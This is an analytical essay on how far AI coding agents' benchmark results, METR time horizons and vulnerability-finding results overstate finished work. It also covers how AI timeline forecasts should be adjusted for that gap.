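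An invoice program is much closer to that case. Suppose a shop sends 1,000 invoices a day and will accept one wrong invoice in ten years, or one in 3.65 million. Testing for that rate requires about 11 million runs without an error, which take less than 13 days at a tenth of a second each. The hard part is again knowing the correct invoice for each of the 11 million orders. Butler and Finelli also noted that checking a result often takes longer than producing it.

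### Hidden faults in mature human software

Hidden faults are evidence against an agent only to the extent that people leave fewer in their own code. In 2026, AI tools found large numbers of hidden faults in software that people had used and maintained for decades.

Much of the evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to search important software for vulnerabilities, faults that an attacker could exploit. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude reported, before anyone had checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The public list includes faults in the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the database PostgreSQL.

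One of the PostgreSQL faults shows why a fault can stay hidden for so long in ordinary use. A program that connects to the database can request either of two kinds of encryption. If the server refuses both and the program keeps switching between the two requests, the server calls the same code again and again without limit. Normal programs would not do this, so millions of realistic test runs could miss the fault, but an attacker can trigger it on purpose. The 3/n rule therefore doesn't help judge whether software is safe from attack.

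Some faults in old projects are recent. One of those listed is in an encryption library's code for ML-DSA, a standard from 2024. Agents may also have written some of the newer code. The list is good evidence that widely used software has many hidden faults, but it doesn't show how many of those faults people introduced rather than agents, or how many there are per thousand lines.

Maintainers have fixed only a small share of the faults Anthropic has reported. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 faults marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own dashboard shows 629 faults for which maintainers have released a patch, including the 217.

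By the larger count, maintainers had patched 12% of the 5,087 faults reported to them. On 22 May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to figures quoted in a message on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026). So the share roughly doubled while the number of reports tripled. The share is low partly because many of the reports are recent.

Some of the reports were also wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without an outside check. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published 34 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the developers decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones, and had yet to assess the other nine. So 24% of the reports they had assessed were valid, compared with 94.2% of those that security firms reviewed.

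We can't apply either rate to all 37,966 candidates. The firms had reviewed only about 17% of them, prioritizing those that looked most serious, and Anthropic's rate also counts real faults that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix. Curl is a single project and may have had fewer real faults left to find than most. But even after removing some duplicates, the 6,009 confirmed findings are enough to show that hidden faults are common in human-written software.

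Most of these faults may never hurt anyone. VulnCheck found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two, though attacks can go unnoticed. This resembles Adams's finding that most faults cause very few failures. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen notes, and its article mistakenly describes the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as faults that somebody else found first. Anthropic's definition covers only repeats of its own findings.

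Hidden faults may now be found sooner than they used to be. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that separate searches increasingly find the same vulnerabilities. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious vulnerability. A company that releases an agent's program can't assume a rare security fault will stay hidden just because customers would take centuries to come across it.

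The same tools could help agents with the remaining work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the academic benchmark CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. An agent that can find old faults in the Linux kernel can presumably search its own code. But Anthropic describes human checking as the bottleneck, so people may still have to confirm the last faults even if agents find them.

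### Comparing faults in AI-written and human-written code

Fault counts from real projects could show whether agents leave more hidden faults than people do, but the unit of comparison can reverse the result. Suppose an agent's invoice program has 12,000 lines and 48 faults, while a person's version has 4,000 lines and 24 faults. The agent's program has fewer faults per thousand lines, four compared with six, but twice as many faults for the same features. Orlanski's team found that agents' code was more repetitive than human code on average, so counting faults per line probably makes agents look better than they are. Counting faults per pull request may make them look worse than they are if their pull requests are larger.

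The number of faults found also depends on how hard people look, as it did when researchers added tests to SWE-bench. If reviewers are more suspicious of AI-written code, they will find more faults in it even when it is no worse. And when a developer and an agent have both edited a function, it often isn't clear which of them introduced a fault.

The human baseline varies too. Cobb and Mills report that programmers who tested and debugged each part of a program left 10 to 30 corrections per thousand lines for later stages, while those who checked it by logical argument left only two to five. Cobb and Mills favoured the second method, so their figures may exaggerate its advantage. On these figures, an agent that left eight corrections per thousand lines would be better than the first group and worse than the second.

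Field data from 2025 and 2026 is also limited because most agent-written programs are too new, and many have too few users, to have revealed their rare faults. In Adams's data, 91% of the faults were so rare that a single user would meet each one less than once in 100 years. Early user reports therefore mainly reveal frequent faults, which are also the ones that ordinary tests catch best.

A fairer comparison would start with programs that agents and people had written from the same requirements. Researchers could run them all on the same random sample of real inputs, count the failures, and assess how serious each one would be. If a person's program failed once in 10,000 runs and an agent's failed twice, they would need roughly 240,000 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A computer could do that in a day if there were a trusted reference program to check the results.

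## Decide how far a forecast should move

Forecasts of AI progress often start with a project like Claude's C compiler. The forecaster estimates that people would have needed many months to write it, and concludes that agents can do work of that length. The forecaster then decides how long a task agents must be able to complete before companies can do without programmers, and extends the recent trend until it reaches that length.

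Unfinished work can cause errors at every step of the reasoning. If the compiler is only partly finished, the fair comparison is with the time people would need to get equally far. If the agents relied on GCC to find their mistakes, the result may not apply to software that has no reference program. Replacing programmers may also require skills that no test has measured, and the trend may be based on tests that don't require finished work. The result could also understate what the agents can do, for example if they stopped early or the tests rejected correct code.

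How far a forecast should move depends on how fast agents are improving. If they are improving quickly, correcting even a large overstatement of what they can do today might delay the predicted date by only a few months.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Many forecasters use METR's time horizon, which expresses an agent's ability as a length of human working time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

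The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the task's length. If t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon, it can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 10 hours and β is 1. The agent then has a 50% chance on a 10-hour task, 80% on a task of two and a half hours, and 33% on a 20-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore two and a half hours.

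The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, nor does it mean that the agent has a 50% chance on every task of that length. For example, METR first put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. In the example above it would be about six minutes, so METR would need many very short tasks to measure it, and these are hard to design and time. A few broken tests would also ruin the result, because even a perfect agent can't reach 99% if 2% of the tests reject correct solutions.

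The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a computer can score them, so they leave out much of the remaining work on real software. METR says that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. It also says that its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who already knew the codebase would be faster. The automatic scoring and the long human times both make the horizon too high as a measure of ordinary programming work.

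### From five hours to a working week

In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 60 minutes, GPT-5's at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes. The doubling time for horizons depended on the starting year. It was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

Those horizons were slightly too high because of a mistake in METR's regularization, a statistical setting that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. METR (2026) corrected the mistake in March, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a corrected horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

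The interval is wide because METR had few tasks hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the enlarged collection nearly saturated. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the point where its curve falls to 50% depends on a handful of results or lies beyond the longest task. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

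On 20 November, METR published new measurements that included much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

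METR also added tasks that depend on judgment, and agents did much worse on these. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what a refund should include when the requirements don't cover it also takes judgment, though it is much easier than designing an experiment.

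The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR happened to hire unusually fast or slow people. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

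But some doublings may represent more improvement than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes, so part of the fast growth after 2023 came from models crossing this easier range. Growth hasn't slowed since they got past it, though, which suggests that their underlying ability has been rising faster.

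### Ord's constant-hazard model

A company that wants software it can rely on cares more about 99% than about 50%. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to estimate the missing figure in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional h of length:

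chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate. The last column assumes a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 13 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 6 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 3.5 minutes |

An agent that finishes half of all week-long tasks could therefore finish 99% of tasks only if they took about half an hour. But if horizons keep doubling every four months, the 99% horizon will also reach a working week after about six more doublings, or two years. Each further nine requires a horizon ten times as long, which takes 3.3 doublings, or 13 months. So in this model, each nine in Karpathy's march of nines takes the same amount of time.

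Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data well. The model is also plausible. If a long task has many steps and failing any one ruins the result, the chances of completing each step multiply, as they do when a program has to pass many independent checks.

However, METR's results for GPT-5 don't fit the simplest version, in which all tasks carry the same risk per minute. Under that version, GPT-5 would have had at most a 63% chance of success on any task of 90 minutes or more, and would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 7% of those tasks. It actually did so on a third. Tasks clearly differ in difficulty for reasons other than length. Each task could still have its own constant risk, but then we can't calculate the 99% horizon from the average.

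The measured 80% horizons are also shorter than Ord's model predicts. For the first models METR studied, they were roughly a quarter to a fifth of the 50% horizon, while Ord's model predicts a third. If the success rate falls faster than expected at first, it has to fall more slowly later to fit the same data. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, Ord's model gives a 0.1% chance of success, while METR's curve with β = 1 gives 9%. Redwood Research observed agents noticing and repairing their own mistakes, which would produce this kind of slow decline because an early mistake wouldn't necessarily ruin the whole task.

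So the model is a useful warning that a 50% horizon is weak evidence of dependable work, but the 1/70 shouldn't be treated as a measurement. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% ones. If that is right, models will reach a given task length later at higher success rates, but the delay won't grow.

### What an overstatement costs in months

Suppose horizons double every D months, and the published horizon is k times too high because the work it counts isn't really finished. The true horizon has to grow by an extra factor of k to reach any given target, which takes log₂ k doublings. So

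delay = D × log₂ k

If agents look eight times as capable as they are, they need three more doublings to reach the apparent level. With a doubling time of four months, that takes one year.

| Overstatement (k) | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 7 months | 9 months | 16 months |
| 8 | 9 months | 12 months | 21 months |
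| 33 | 15 months | 20 months | 35 months |

The same overstatement shifts a forecast by less time when progress is faster. The formula also converts ordinary uncertainty into months. With a four-month doubling time, ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 equals about five months, and the whole confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, equals almost 15 months.

Finding k requires fitting the curve again, counting only work that maintainers accepted. METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests isn't enough to set k at 2, because halving the success rate doesn't necessarily halve the horizon. Suppose maintainers accept the same share of passing work at every task length, and β is 1. If they accept 75%, an agent needs to pass the tests two thirds of the time for half its work to be accepted. That happens on tasks half as long, so k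 is 2. If they accept 60%, k is 5. If they accept only 50%, the agent would have to pass every test on every task, so there is no 50% horizon. These results would change if maintainers accept a larger share of short changes than of long ones, as they may well do.

The delay formula also assumes that k stays the same. Suppose agents have a published horizon of 40 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. The published horizon doubles every four months, but the horizon on finished work is eight times shorter and may grow at a different rate.

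| How the horizon for finished work grows | Months until it reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| No overstatement, doubling every 4 months | 23 |
| Eight times shorter, doubling every 4 months | 35 |
| Eight times shorter, doubling every 6 months | 52 |
| Eight times shorter, doubling every 3 months | 26 |

If the gap between scores and finished work stays constant, it moves the forecast date back by a year. If finished work improves more slowly than the scores, the delay is almost two and a half years, and longer for more distant targets. If finished work improves faster, most of the delay disappears. Whether the gap is growing therefore matters more than how large it is today.

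Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark results and real work is large and growing. Naam compared horizons inferred from public benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September, the benchmark-based horizon was 26.7 hours and OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes, a 133-fold gap. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap means a delay of 20 months, and a 133-fold gap means 28 months.

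These factors are probably too high. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than a METR measurement. If GPT-6 Astra's working week is a 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would be only about 10 hours with β = 1. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks nobody could complete, such as a request based on a mistake. If 15% of a company's tasks are like that, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which cuts its horizon to a quarter. That alone could account for two of the five doublings in a factor of 33. Naam's comparison is still a good reason to expect much shorter horizons on real work, because the internal data covers messy tasks that benchmarks leave out.

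### How forecasters allowed for the gap

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. One of the two methods behind its timeline treated the gap as a series of delays. The forecasters estimated when AI would match people on a research benchmark, then added time for skills the benchmark didn't test, such as handling large codebases and working without ready-made feedback. This let readers disagree with each delay separately, but the forecasters had to guess most of them.

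Their later AI Futures Model predicts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version accounted for the gap between benchmark scores and real ability by requiring a longer time horizon for this milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, first set the requirement at tasks that take a human three years, completed with an 80% success rate. That is far longer than most programming tasks, so it left a lot of room for benchmarks to overstate ability.

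In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut the requirement to one year "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", the Claude model also used to build the C compiler. By the delay formula, a threefold cut brings the date forward by about six months with a four-month doubling. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so this one judgment could explain roughly a third of the change. People worried about the last 20% should examine this step most closely, because it relies on an overall impression of a model instead of a measurement.

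Anyone who adjusts such a forecast should first check what it already includes. If a forecaster requires a one-year horizon because benchmarks leave out the messy parts of the job, a reader who divides the current horizon by eight for the same reason counts the gap twice.

METR's small review study of August 2025, in which none of the 15 changes was ready to merge, led to a similar argument. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters write, called the result a reason not to base forecasts heavily on time horizons, but still considered the horizon trend the best single piece of evidence. Another expected the effort of finishing to grow in proportion to a task's difficulty, which would make it a constant factor that delays the forecast by a fixed amount. The same commenter predicted that better training would solve the problem in roughly a year. The problem remained in November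 2026, when more than a third of the best models' working solutions still failed on quality in Senior SWE-Bench.

By August 2026, the forecasters had lost confidence in horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no change, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

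Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that it would have to reach 20, and that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. In principle, uplift accounts for the remaining work, because time an engineer spends repairing an agent's code is subtracted from the time saved. But the estimate relied partly on surveys, and the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

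The delay formula also applies here, with k as the factor by which (uplift − 1) is overstated. If the true uplift were 1.2, the upper end of METR's follow-up trial, the forecast date would be about 12 months later. If the true uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, the date would be 23 months later. METR considers both uplift figures too low, so these delays are closer to worst cases than to best guesses.

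The forecasts then moved the other way within three months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led the forecasters to conclude that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance for November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of the forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

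This evidence avoids one weakness of demonstrations, because METR assessed AI's effect on a company's actual research, not a program that looks nearly finished. But METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check how much of this estimate depends on finished work, so the estimate deserves less weight than a published measurement with the same error range.

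### Forecasters have more often been too cautious

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most had predicted too little progress. If unfinished software regularly fooled forecasters, we would expect them to predict too much. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still predicted too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

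A benchmark score can rise faster than expected without reflecting finished work. FrontierMath's answers are easy to check, so we would expect agents to do best on tests like it. Revenue is better evidence of finished work. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Customers rarely keep paying for software help that takes more time than it saves, although they may pay for a good first draft and finish it themselves.

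In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out with a horizon of 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. Cotra also pointed to Anthropic's compiler and Cursor's browser, which were imperfect but better than most people had expected. In March, within seven weeks of the first forecast, Cotra raised the estimate to over 100 hours.

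Cotra also had a reason to think the remaining growth might be easier. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a month-long project splits naturally into parts. If a year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra didn't expect this to work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. On Planned Obsolescence, the blog where the forecast appeared, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026.

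The working week that METR reported in November is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well below the revised forecast from March. The comparison isn't exact, since METR had changed its tasks and newer models may do better. But it suggests that the January forecast was too low, as Cotra thought, and that the revision went too far.

Other forecasters had also expected too much. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought it plausible that agents would reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. That month, he reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later.

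*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. In August 2026, they put the pace at 70% to 90%. One of the clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best model reached 74.5%. Forecasters in a separate survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. The flawed tests that OpenAI later found in the benchmark may explain part of that miss.

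So forecasters erred in both directions, but those who expected slow progress made the larger errors. None of these records directly tests whether the last 20% was getting done, since most of the predictions were about scores, horizons or money.

### The Remote Labor Index counts only finished work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes much closer to such a test. It tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent gets credit for a project only if human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's, so an attractive draft with a missing part scores zero.

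When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, while the best models were already solving about four fifths of SWE-bench Verified. We can't attribute the whole difference to unfinished work, because the projects differ from that benchmark in many ways. For example, many involve design, video or architecture instead of programming. But anyone who had inferred from coding scores that agents could replace most freelancers would have been badly wrong.

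In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each completed about 21%.

We can roughly compare this with the time-horizon trend. With β = 1, an agent's odds of success on a given task rise in proportion to its horizon. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about twelvefold in the 13 months between the two results, which would have raised 2.5% to about 24%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to that, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored far above it. So on this measure, finished work improved at least as fast as METR's trend. The calculation is crude, because nobody has shown that METR's curve applies to freelance projects, and the result is above the trend only because of one model.

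The rise and the progress on ProgramBench, where a score of zero lasted about a week, both count strongly against the idea that the gap between mostly working and finished can't close. Neither shows that the suspicion was wrong in 2025, when judges rejected almost everything agents delivered, as sceptics said. But sceptics would have been wrong to assume that this would still be true a year later.

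The gap also hasn't closed everywhere. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. More than half of the Remote Labor Index is still undone. Naam's data suggests slower improvement on work inside AI companies, which may depend more on judgment and knowing the organisation than freelance projects do.

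For work with clear requirements and a way to check the result, it therefore seems reasonable to treat the remaining gap as a fixed delay. At the recent pace, an overstatement of two to eight times makes a date 4 to 12 months later, which is less than the uncertainty about the pace itself. Horizons would take 17 months to grow from 40 hours to 2,000 if they doubled every three months, and 39 months if they doubled every seven. For work that depends on judgment, nobody has a long enough series of measurements to know whether the gap is shrinking, so a forecaster should both move the middle of the date range and widen the range.
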